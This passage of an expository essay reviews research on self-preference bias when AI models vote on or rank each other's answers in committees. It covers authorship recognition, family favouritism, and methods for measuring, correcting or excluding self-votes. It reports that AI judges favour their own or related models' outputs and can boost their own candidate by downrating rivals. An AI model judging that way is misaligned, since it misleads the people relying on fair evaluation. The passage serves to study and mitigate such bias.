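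If the voters need arguments, the editor can attach one short argument to each candidate, all of similar length and in a neutral tone. The committee can also vote once without the arguments and once with them. Hao and colleagues' results suggest also repeating the vote without arguments, to see how many models change their votes when they have seen nothing new.

### The same text under different names

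Showing names had a clear effect in Tian and colleagues' experiment, but the answers also differed between models. Other researchers have shown models identical text under different names, so any change in the ratings must come from the name. Several found little or no effect.

In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) told models either that they had written an answer themselves or that another model had. Across 40 model versions, labeling an answer as the model's own raised ratings by only 0.105 points on a seven-point scale. In a related test, 34 versions had to decide whether to correct wrong answers, and they corrected every one under both labels.

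Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, swapped the names on four cybersecurity plans written by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. On a six-point scale, ChatGPT rated a plan 0.33 points higher under its own name, while Gemini rated a plan 0.26 points lower under its own name. The average effect across the four judges was zero. *The Quiet Bundling* found no meaningful favouritism when the coding agents Claude Code and Codex rated 25 pieces of code under random author names. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), showing which models wrote a set of medical answers slightly reduced self-preference.

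*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. Ten models rated sets of story elements labelled either as "your own selection" or as another model's. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, and all ten models gave higher scores with it. It made no difference which model had actually selected the elements. For research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of ten but lowered the feasibility score.

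The results may differ because judging a story's potential leaves more room for bias than checking an answer or a piece of code. If so, a committee that votes on open-ended questions has more reason to hide names than one that votes on maths problems. A shift of a tenth of a point, which hardly matters in a rating, can also decide a vote between two candidates that a model considers almost equal.

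A model's reputation can also influence voters who see its name. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude's text scored 60% when labelled as Claude's and 18% when labelled as Gemini's. Reputation might explain part of GPT-5's success in Tian and colleagues' experiment, since the other three models could see its name too. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found that models in a debate deferred to their peers far more often than they clung to their own answers. Removing the names reduced both tendencies.

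Labels that express a judgement seem to have more effect than names. When Malacaria and Zhang labelled a deliberately poor plan "optimal defender", its average score rose from 1.76 to 3.44 out of six. A running tally is a similar label, because it shows each voter which candidate the others consider best.

### Recognising an author without a name

Replacing names with letters, as Karpathy's LLM Council does, only works if the voter has no other way of knowing which answer is its own. If a model votes in the same conversation in which it wrote its proposal, it can look back and see what it wrote. Starting a new conversation removes that record, but the model may still recognise its own writing.

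Early evidence suggested that models could recognise their own writing to some extent. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) asked models to pick out their own news summaries. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, according to a later review in *Style, Not Self* (2026). Llama 2 couldn't tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Training models to recognise their own text better also made them favour it more, which suggests that recognition is one cause of self-preference.

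Later results are mixed. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten newer models on text that all ten had written and concluded that they could not recognise their own. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) found that stronger models tend to be better at it, but partly because they attribute text they consider good to themselves, which is often correct for a strong model. A correct guess made this way doesn't show that the model recognised its own style.

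A model can also react to its own text without being asked about it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain models were about each next word as they read. In one comparison, all five models were less uncertain when reading their own text than when reading any other model's. The effect was almost absent in the smallest models tested and largest in the biggest. This could make a model's own answer easier for it to follow, though the measurement doesn't show that the model would vote for it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is more closely related to voting. It found that judges favoured their own outputs more strongly when they recognised them.

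Much of this recognition depends on surface features, which an editor can change. *Style, Not Self* concludes that such features explain how models attribute code to its authors. It also cites an experiment in which equalising length alone removed most of one small model's ability to recognise its own text. Rewriting the candidates in a uniform style and length, as an editor might do anyway when merging them, should therefore make authorship harder to detect.

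Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether rewording answers makes models less likely to prefer their own. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced the preference, but it came back when the researchers removed differences in style more completely. They suggest that models can recognise an answer by its meaning as well as its wording.

Chae and colleagues' experiment shows that a model's choices can identify it even when it writes nothing. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, and a simple program could tell which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The models themselves don't seem to have used this information. When they judged the selections without labels, they showed no overall preference for their own, after the researchers adjusted for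 the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge.

In the sleep study, an editor can rewrite model C's proposal so that its wording doesn't reveal that C wrote it. The rewritten proposal will still identify the lack of a control group, which C picked as the plan's most important weakness when it answered alone. C may well vote for it for the same reason, whether or not it recognises the proposal as its own.

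## How self-votes distort the result and how to measure them

A self-vote affects the count in the same way whatever the model's reason for casting it. If every model votes for its own candidate and no two candidates match, each candidate gets one vote. The votes then add no information to the list of candidates, and the tie-breaking rule picks the winner.

### What self-votes do to the count

When nearly all the votes are self-votes, the few others decide the result. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 cast 81% of its votes for its own answer even with the names hidden. Suppose all four members of a committee voted this way, independently of each other and each with a different answer. The expected number of outside votes per question would be

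$$4 \times (1 - 0.81) = 0.76$$

On 43% of questions ($0.81^4$), every model would vote for its own answer and all four candidates would tie. On another 40%, exactly one model would vote for a rival's answer, which would win with two votes, so that model would in effect choose the winner. The real committee tied on only 14.1% of questions, so its members can't all have voted like this.

Giving each model more votes doesn't solve the problem if it also has enough proposals of its own to use them on. In HybridQuestion, Zhao and colleagues had six models each propose 100 items and then approve 100 of the 600. If every model approved only its own items, all 600 would tie with one vote each, and the vote couldn't determine which 100 to keep.

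Now suppose each model approves 90 of its own items and 10 of its rivals'. If the 60 outside votes go to 60 different items that already have their author's approval, those items have two votes each and advance. A draw among the 480 items with one vote each fills the other 40 places.

In the sleep-study vote, four of the five ballots were self-votes:

| Candidate | Authors | Self-votes | Outside votes |
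|---|---|---|---|
| X (the sample is too small) | A, B, E | 3 | 0 |
| Y (there is no control group) | C | 1 | 1 |
| Z (the outcome is self-reported) | D | 0 | 0 |

X won, but all its votes came from models that had proposed it. X may still be right. Three models proposed it separately, which is some evidence in its favour, but the researcher already had that evidence from the proposals, before any votes were cast.

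### Deserved and undeserved self-votes

A model can vote for itself often because its answers are good or because it is biased toward them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by having an AI judge choose between its own answer and a rival's. An independent standard, such as an answer key, determines which answer is better.

Let $q$ be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better. Let $a$ be the judge's average probability of voting for itself in those pairs, and $b$ its average probability of doing so when its answer is worse. The judge's bias is the share of votes it gives itself minus the share it deserves:

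$$\text{bias} = \underbrace{(1-q)\,b}_{\text{undeserved votes}} - \underbrace{q\,(1-a)}_{\text{deserved votes it withheld}}$$

Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 60% of pairs, and the judge votes for it in 90% of those pairs and 40% of the rest. The judge then gives its own answer 70% of its votes, which is ten points too many, because 16% of its votes wrongly go to its own answer and 6% wrongly go to the other answer.

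The two kinds of mistake can cancel out. If the same judge voted for itself in 80% of the pairs it should win and 30% of those it should lose, its overall bias would be zero, but 12% of its votes would go to its own answer when that answer was worse. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on $b$, the rate at which a judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse.

A high value of $b$ doesn't prove favouritism either. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones and picks at random will choose its own worse answer half the time. This matters because a model often judges badly on the questions it answers badly.

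### Comparing with another model's bad answer

Roytburg and colleagues' solution is to check how the judge treats somebody else's bad answer to the same question:

1. Take a question on which the judge's answer is worse than a rival's.
2. Record the judge's probability of voting for its own answer over the rival's.
3. Swap the judge's answer for one by a third model that is also worse than the rival's, and record the probability again.
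4. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the result over many questions.

The difference is the extra support a judge gives an answer because it is the judge's own. The table shows the results for six sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from Alibaba, on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Size | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference in points |
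|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 | 37.6% | 32.7% | +4.9 |
| 14 | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The smallest model was close to guessing, although it looks the most biased without the control. The largest model picked its own worse answers least often, but it was still more than twice as likely to pick them as worse answers from another model.

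The researchers applied the control to four earlier experiments, covering 54 combinations of model and dataset. The extra support for a model's own answer remained statistically significant in 28 of these combinations (52%) and was zero or negative in 21.

Across all tests except four on news summaries, the control reduced measured self-preference by an average of 89.6%, leaving about a tenth. These detailed results support the paper's introduction, which attributes 89.6% of the self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. The abstract, however, can be read as saying that the surviving cases contain 89.6% of it.

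That average includes cases where the control reversed the effect, which makes the remaining effect look smaller. In the 28 combinations that stayed significant, about a quarter of the original figure remained on average. The extra support in those cases ranged from 1 to 23 percentage points, enough to change a close vote.

In the four tests on news summaries, which repeated the experiment in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own worse summaries than for other models' worse summaries. This weakens the best-known early evidence that models favour their own text. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, and its judgments may differ from a human reader's.

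A similar problem affects the open-ended requests, where three other AI models set the standard by majority vote. Two answers can also lose to the same rival without being equally bad. Roytburg and colleagues restricted the third model's answers to those that made the same mistake as the judge, and then to those from models of similar ability. Both checks gave consistent but less precise results. The first suggests that judges do more than stand by a mistaken belief.

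A committee could use merged candidates to run a version of this check on its own votes. Models A, B and E all proposed X, so they presumably share the opinion behind it. If the editor kept A's wording, only A would be voting for its own text. Over many questions, the committee could compare how often the model whose wording was kept votes for the merged candidate with how often the other models that proposed it do. A higher rate for the first would suggest a preference for its own text, since all of them started with the same opinion. A single vote like the sleep study's, in which A, B and E all chose X, can't show this.

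### Answer Rank Bias

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* measures self-preference without an answer key. Every model ranks every answer, and Answer Rank Bias compares the rank that a model gives its own answer with the average rank the same answer gets from everyone else. If $r_k$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to the answer by model $j$, and there are $n$ judges, then

$$D_j = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_k - r_j$$

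Since first place is rank 1, a positive value means the model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. All the judges rank the same text, so a model gets no penalty for writing well.

Suppose each of the five models writes a full review of the sleep study, and then all five rank the reviews. Three of the reviews get these ranks:

| Review by | Rank from its author | Ranks from the other four | Average of the four | Answer Rank Bias |
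|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 4, 4, 5, 3 | 4 | +2 |
| D | 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | +1 |

If each model could vote for only one review, only A would vote for its own, and its review would deserve the vote. C and D would also vote for A's review, so counting self-votes would miss their bias. That bias could still affect a Borda count, which uses each model's whole ranking.

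The study used eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. Each model answered 620 medical questions that practising US doctors had submitted to an online service, then ranked all eight answers to each question, which were shown in random order and without names. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The two middle columns of the table are derived from the study's reported averages.

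| Model | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other seven | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

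All eight values are positive and statistically significant. The two Qwen models ranked their own answers near the bottom, but still ranked them higher than the other models did.

The order of the models in this table should be read with some caution, because a model has little room to move its own answer up when the other judges already rank it near the top. They gave Opus an average rank of about 2, so its bias could hardly exceed one place, and the measured value of 0.97 was close to that limit.

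The average of 1.22 is also slightly inflated, because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes some of the others down, which worsens their outside ranks. If all eight judges moved their own answers up by 1.07 places, the formula would give about 1.22.

Self-votes had a modest effect on the overall result. Claude Opus 5 comes first whether or not the models' rankings of their own answers count. GPT-5.6 Sol is fourth and Claude Sonnet 5 fifth when those rankings count, and the two swap places when they don't. With eight judges, each model's biased ranking of its own answer is combined with seven rankings from other models. In a committee of three, there would be only two others. A plurality vote can also be more sensitive to self-votes because it counts only first choices, so a judge who moves its own answer from second place to first gives it a whole extra vote.

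The judges also scored each answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria, and the scores sometimes contradicted the ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. Raw scores are a poor way to detect self-preference because a strict judge can give its own answers low scores and give other models' answers even lower ones.

The bias also appeared when the eight models acted as doctors in 200 simulated consultations. It was smaller there, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and did not clearly change as the conversations got longer. On the written questions, the bias did not clearly vary by medical specialty.

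Answer Rank Bias uses the other models' average as its standard, and those models can be wrong. If one judge correctly identifies its own answer as the best and seven others overlook it, the formula counts the disagreement as bias. The researchers had not yet completed their comparison with doctors' judgements, so the study doesn't establish which rankings were medically sound.

A committee that merges duplicates can adapt the measure by comparing the average rank a candidate gets from its authors with the average rank it gets from everyone else. The result is harder to interpret for short answers than for long ones, because an author such as model C would probably rank its point highly even if another model had written it.

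### Models that vote against themselves

Some models have the opposite bias. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on 100 open-ended requests. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all the answers from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point.

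Each of the 20 models then chose twice between its own answer and an equally good one, with the order reversed the second time. A choice counted as self-preference only if the model picked its own answer both times. For a baseline, the researchers had the same model compare two answers by other models. They designated one of the two in advance and recorded how often the model picked it both times.

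| Model | Picked its own answer both times | Picked the designated answer both times | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, by 9 to 31 points. Nine significantly disfavoured them, by 4 to 23 points. The other three, including Grok-4-Fast and Llama-3.2-3B in the table, showed no significant bias. But Llama-3.2-3B's score was almost zero because it hardly ever chose the same answer twice, whoever had written it, so it would be a useless voter.

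Claude Sonnet 4.5's result contrasts with the medical study, in which both Claude models favoured themselves. The two studies used different model versions and different questions. The standard of quality may also matter, because Claude may not consider two answers equal when GPT-5 and Gemini do, for reasons unrelated to who wrote them. When three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality, they agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. The researchers had deliberately chosen close cases, but the measurement relies on those cases.

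Yang and colleagues' baseline probably doesn't remove all of the effect of a judge's general taste in style, though they say it does. For example, a judge might like bulleted lists and always write them. In the baseline, the designated answer can come from either of two other models, so lists help that answer no more often than they hurt it. In the main test, lists always help the judge's own answer. The judge would therefore seem to prefer its own answers even if it liked everyone's lists equally.

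A vote counts the same whether it comes from taste or favouritism. Whoever runs a committee should still measure each model's bias separately, because opposite biases can cancel out in an average. For example, the average bias of LongCat-Flash-Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is only about four points, but in a committee with both, LongCat's proposals would tend to get one vote too many and Claude's one too few.

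Stronger models were not reliably less biased. Several could easily tell good answers from bad ones but still favoured their own when the quality was equal. Choosing the most capable models as voters therefore doesn't guarantee fair votes on their own answers.

### Judging by a checklist

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tests whether models still favor their own answers when they judge with a rubric, here a list of yes-or-no requirements. Twelve models produced answers and then judged whether each answer met each requirement.

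Some of the requirements were objective, such as using no commas or passing a code test, so a program could check every verdict on them. The researchers counted how often each judge wrongly passed an answer on a requirement that the answer had failed. They divided each judge's error rate for its own answers by its error rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

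On the coding tests, eight of the twelve judges had ratios significantly above 1. Most of these were between 1.2 and 2.2, but GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio compares two kinds of rare mistake, and the bias affected few verdicts overall. Difficulty doesn't fully explain GPT-5's high ratio, which stayed above 7 in three of the four groups when the researchers grouped the code by how hard it was to judge.

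On the simpler instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly above it. Some self-preference therefore remained even with a perfectly objective checklist, though it was often small.

The researchers also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, and took the majority vote of five AI judges as the standard. After adjusting for how strict each model was overall, they found that GPT-5 scored itself almost five points too high out of 100, and the smallest model in Google's Gemma family scored itself eleven points too high. Some models were harder on themselves than on others. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication than for criteria about accuracy.

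Removing the checklist from the medical ranking study had little effect on the models' bias. When they ranked the answers to 100 of its questions on overall quality alone, their average bias was 1.26 places. Criteria may still make a vote easier to explain.

Direct comparison seems to make the bias worse. On the simple instructions, judges favoured their own answers much more when they chose between two answers than when they checked requirements or scored each answer. The researchers suggest that seeing the answers side by side helps a judge identify its own. Voting on a catalogue also puts the answers side by side, so it may worsen the bias too.

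### Votes for related models

An outside vote can still come from a model closely related to the candidate's author. If models C and D came from the same developer, for example, D's vote would be weaker evidence for Y.

In the medical ranking study, models ranked the two answers from their own developer 1.27 places higher than other developers' models did. The researchers point out that this figure includes each model's rankings of its own answers, so it doesn't separate family preference from self-preference.

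A model's bias towards its own answers can be roughly separated from its bias towards its relative's, because half the rankings within a family are of the other model's answer. If models favoured only their own answers, including rankings of the relative's answers should have cut the bias to about 0.6 places, but it stayed at 1.27. Combining this figure with the 1.22 for individual models suggests that, on these questions, a model's own answers gained about 1.4 places and its relative's about 1.2, making votes for a relative nearly as biased as self-votes.

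The experiments in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) do not need such a calculation, because no judge scores its own answer. Any favouritism between a judge and other models in its family must therefore come from the family connection.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used people's preferences as the standard. Human annotators and twelve AI judges compared the same 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. In nine of the twelve cases examined where a judge assessed its own answers or those of a related model, it favoured that model's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. The bias was largest for overall quality and for how natural the text sounded, and smallest for safety.

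The pattern within families was uneven. GPT-5 favoured GPT-4's answers by 11 points, but GPT-4o-mini disfavoured them by 7 while favouring its own by 10. Llama-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own. Judges from the same family agreed with each other barely more than unrelated judges did. Only one person annotated each pair, and a second reviewed the work, so the human standard includes some individual taste.

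In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write captions for 4,500 images and score each other's captions as well as their own. After adjusting for caption quality and judge strictness, they found that all twelve favoured their own captions. They also found links between models that the developers' names would not reveal.

Four of the models came from different developers but were built on Qwen, and they tended to favour each other, doing so in nine of the twelve ordered pairs. LLaVA-1.5, an older model, favoured two later models that had reused parts of its training data or components. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favoured each other, although they have no publicly known connection of this kind.

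Whoever runs the committee should therefore record what each model was built on, as well as who made it. If that information isn't public, they can look for pairs of models that repeatedly rank each other's candidates higher than the rest of the committee does.

### AI-written and human-written answers

AI judges may also favour AI writing in general. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) collected four research plans for each of eight projects, one written by a person and three by AI. Like criticisms of a sleep study, research plans have no answer key. Reviewers scored all 32 plans without knowing who had written them.

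The AI reviewers scored AI-written plans about a point higher than human-written ones, while the human reviewers showed no such difference. The gap came mostly from a few projects, and the result depended on how much effort each human author had made. With only eight human plans, one or two hurried ones could account for much of the gap.

If AI wrote every candidate in the catalogue, a general preference for AI writing helps them all about equally and may not change the winner. The preference becomes a problem if the researcher adds a criticism they wrote, because even the outside votes could then be biased against it. Separating outside votes from self-votes would not reveal that bias.

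## Removing self-votes and what that costs

The simplest way to handle self-votes is not to count them. In the sleep study, this turns X's three-to-two win into a one-to-zero win for Y. Only D's vote for Y is left because the other four models all voted for their own candidates, so D alone decides the winner.

The researcher could instead ask those four models to vote again, this time for a candidate they didn't propose. A, B and E would then have to support Y or Z, although all three think X is the main weakness. If they chose Y and C chose X, Y would win four votes to one. Asking for a replacement vote can therefore turn a model's opinion into support for a rival candidate, whereas leaving out the self-vote just discards that opinion.

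Removing self-votes loses less information when models give full rankings, because a model that can't rank its own answer still ranks all the others. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had six models rank one another's answers and their own. They combined the rankings with the Kemeny–Young method, which finds the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters' rankings. On general questions, leaving out self-rankings moved the newest GPT-4o from an average place of 2.40 to 2.71, and no other model moved by more than 0.13.

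Removing self-votes can change which model wins, although Gao and colleagues call such differences small. On a set of maths questions, GPT-4o scored 2.25 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.37 when self-rankings counted, where lower is better. Without self-rankings, Claude led with 2.33 to GPT-4o's 2.51. The rankings with self-votes matched human preferences slightly better overall, so removing them doesn't necessarily improve the result.

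### Fewer voters for popular answers

Barring self-votes also penalises answers that several models found independently. Approval ballots make this easy to see. Call a model eligible to vote on a candidate if it didn't propose that candidate, and suppose the five models approve the sleep study's candidates as follows:

| Candidate | Eligible voters | Approvals from them | Approval share |
|---|---|---|---|
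| X (the sample is too small) | C, D | C, D | 100% |
| Y (there is no control group) | A, B, D, E | A, B, D | 75% |
| Z (the outcome is self-reported) | A, B, C, E | E | 25% |

Y wins by three approvals to two if the committee counts approvals. X wins if the committee compares shares, which it calculates for each candidate $c$ in a committee of $n$ voters as

$$\text{share}(c) = \frac{\text{outside approvals of } c}{n - |\mathrm{auth}(c)|}$$

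Three of the five models proposed X, so it can get at most two outside approvals. If a fourth model had also proposed it, it could get at most one. Raw counts therefore put answers at a disadvantage when several models agreed on them before seeing a list.

Shares remove this penalty but can be based on very few votes. Two approvals out of two are weaker evidence than twenty out of twenty, although both give 100%. A common remedy is to add one imaginary approval and one imaginary rejection to every candidate. X then scores 3/4 and Y scores 4/6, so X still wins, but by a smaller margin. A candidate with four authors and one approving outsider would drop from 100% to 2/3, which ties it with Y.

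If all five models had proposed X, none would be eligible to vote on it. Its share would be zero divided by zero without the imaginary votes and 1/2 with them. X would then rank behind Y despite being the only point that every model raised, which is absurd and suggests that proposals should also count toward a point's score.

### Counting proposals as support

Suppose the committee gives each proposal a weight $w$, where an outside approval is worth 1. X then scores $2 + 3w$ and Y scores $3 + w$, so X wins if $w$ is more than one half. The threshold is the same in the original vote if each self-vote counts for $w$, because X then has $3w$ votes and Y has $1 + w$. Barring self-votes sets $w$ to 0, and counting them in full sets it to 1.

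The case for a high weight is the same as for self-consistency. If models tend to make different mistakes, an answer that three of them reach separately probably has merit. Similarly, a researcher would take a criticism seriously if three colleagues raised it independently.

However, the models may just share a habit, as in Parikh's test, where nearly every tree they named was an oak. Small samples are such a common criticism of studies that I expect models to raise it whether or not sample size is the main problem. A proposal also shows only that a point came to mind first. Model D, for example, proposed Z but preferred Y once it saw the list.

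A committee that counts both a model's proposal and its vote for the same candidate counts one opinion twice, so it should count only one of them. It should also set the weight before the vote, because anyone who sets it afterwards can choose the winner.

Some evidence suggests that self-assessments are less informative than outside ones but still useful. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had twelve models score their own and one another's answers. On 264 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the models' self-scores had a correlation of 0.538 with their actual accuracy, compared with 0.904 for peer scores. This comparison overstates the advantage of peer judgment, because each peer score averages eleven judges, while each self-score comes from a single judge with its own standards. The result supports giving self-votes a weight below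 1 but doesn't establish whether that weight should be above one half.

### Barring votes from the same family

The reasons to distrust self-votes also apply to votes for models from the same family. In *Who Judges Matters*, no judge scored its own answers, yet all four families of open models got more support from their own family's judge than from the other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing the make-up of the panel from one that balanced the families changed the winner in 18.5% of comparisons.

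Hiding names is unlikely to prevent this. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge, word by word, as text from other families. Adjusting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, though this doesn't prove that predictability caused the effect.

Removing votes can leave a small committee with none to count. If C and D came from the same developer, a family rule would remove D's vote for Y. That was the only outside vote in the original count, so all three candidates would have zero. On the approval ballots, Y would still have two approvals from three eligible voters.

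Every such rule also means that different candidates are scored by different judges. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, used a panel of three AI judges, and 11 of the 25 models it tested shared a developer with one of them. Removing the related judge left the top model in place and showed no sign that judges favored models from their own developer. However, the scores changed by an amount that depended on how lenient the removed judge was.

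Some judges are much more lenient than others. When eleven models graded the same conversations in *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), the average mark each judge gave ranged from 0.40 to 0.72. That spread is slightly wider than the one between the models being graded, whose averages ranged from 0.33 to 0.63. So X's perfect approval share would mean little if C and D approve nearly everything.

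A committee can correct for this by comparing each mark with the judge's usual mark. In Margalit and colleagues' experiment, such corrections moved no model by more than two places and left the top five in the same order. But lenient and strict judges largely cancelled out there because each answer had eleven judges, while X has only two.

### Correcting for each model's bias

Instead of barring self-votes, the program can measure how much each model favours its own answers and subtract that amount. If C usually scores its own answers half a point higher than the other models do, the program takes half a point off C's score for Y.

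Applying the same deduction to every model's self-votes would be a mistake. The judges in Chae and colleagues' experiment showed no overall preference for their own unlabelled selections, but the effect varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Some models in Yang and colleagues' tests disfavoured their own answers, and a uniform deduction would penalise those models twice.

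Differences in answer quality can distort estimates of each model's bias. *Who Judges Matters* compared different judges' support for the same family's answers and found a bias of 7.6 percentage points in both the Qwen and Yi judges. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families made the Qwen judge look strongly biased, at 16 points, and the Yi judge almost neutral, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. A correction based on this second comparison would have penalized Qwen for its better answers and left most of Yi's bias in place.

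If models related to the judge help set the standard of quality, that standard can also hide the judge's bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* used a panel of AI judges as its standard in one test. With related models on the panel, an OpenAI model listed as GPT-120B had a self-preference ratio of 1.00, meaning no self-preference. Without them, its ratio was 1.26. GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, while most other models' ratios hardly changed. *Play Favorites* (2025) avoids the problem by removing each family's judgements and answers before calculating the reference scores for that family.

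*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) raises a more basic objection. If a judge's bias is correlated with real quality, comparisons alone can't separate the two, and any correction depends on what the analyst assumed beforehand. The paper recommends checking against examples of known quality, or designing paired comparisons that separate bias from quality. For a committee that reviews study plans, the examples might be plans with planted flaws.

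A single vote is harder to adjust than a score, but a committee can estimate how much evidence it provides. The judge in the earlier example votes for itself in 90% of the pairs in which its answer is better and in 40% of the pairs in which it is worse. A self-vote from this judge multiplies the odds that its answer is better by $0.9/0.4 = 2.25$, while a vote for the rival divides those odds by $0.6/0.1 = 6$. A biased model's vote against itself is therefore much stronger evidence than its vote for itself, which is a reason to pay attention when D votes against Z.

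### Voters who proposed nothing

Using separate models as voters avoids most of these calculations. No voter has proposed a candidate, so every voter can vote on every candidate, and X loses no votes for having three authors. The disadvantages are the cost of extra models and the risk that the new voters are related to the proposers or are worse judges.

Outside judges sometimes confirm a model's high ranking of itself. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored seven models for use in a student policy assistant and put itself first. Two judges from outside the seven, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B, also put GPT-5.4 first and largely agreed on the rest. GPT-5.4's scores differed from theirs no more for itself than for the other six models. With only seven candidates, though, this check could easily have missed a modest bias.

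In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) studied judging panels with and without the model that wrote the answer being judged. They had 15 open models turn 82 plain-language requests into database queries. A query counted as correct if it gave the same results as a human-written one on ten separate databases. The six best models then served as judges, in every possible panel of one to six members. A panel accepted a query only if all its members judged it correct.

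The researchers scored each panel by the share of correct queries it accepted minus the share of wrong ones it accepted. A perfect panel scores 1, and one that can't tell correct queries from wrong ones scores 0. The best single judges scored just under 0.4 across all the queries. Panels of two or three did slightly better, while panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones.

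The value of letting a model judge its own queries depended on the model. CodeLlama 34B scored about 0 when it judged its own queries, while the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models scored above 0.8 on the same queries. Some two-model panels that included a strong model scored close to 1 on that model's queries. Ullah and Serwadda conclude that self-judging helps the best models and can be useless or harmful for weaker ones, and they advise testing panels with and without the model that wrote the queries.

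Two reasons count against applying this conclusion to propose-then-vote. First, the strongest models solved almost all of the 82 tasks, so a near-perfect score on their queries may depend on catching a handful of errors. Second, the unanimity rule makes self-preference fairly harmless, because any other judge can veto a bad query that its author approves. Under plurality, an author that prefers its own candidate adds a full vote to it.

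### Helping yourself without a self-vote

A model that can't vote for itself can still affect its own candidate's chances by how it votes on the others. On the approval ballots above, X wins with a share of 100% to Y's 75%. If C approves Z, the weakest candidate, instead of X, then X falls to 50% and C's own candidate, Y, wins. Approval shares make this easier because C is one of only two models eligible to vote on X, so it controls half of X's score.

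This needn't be deliberate, because a model that underrates every answer that differs from its own has the same effect on the count. Margalit and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their method, which excludes self-ratings but still lets a model improve its rank by giving its competitors low ratings.

Economists have studied rules that close this loophole. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, consider a group that must award a prize to one of its members. They call a rule impartial if no member's ballot ever affects whether that member wins. If $\varphi$ is the rule, $x_i$ and $x_i'$ are any two ballots that member $i$ could cast, and $x_{-i}$ is everyone else's ballots, then

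$$\varphi(x_i, x_{-i}) = i \iff \varphi(x_i', x_{-i}) = i$$

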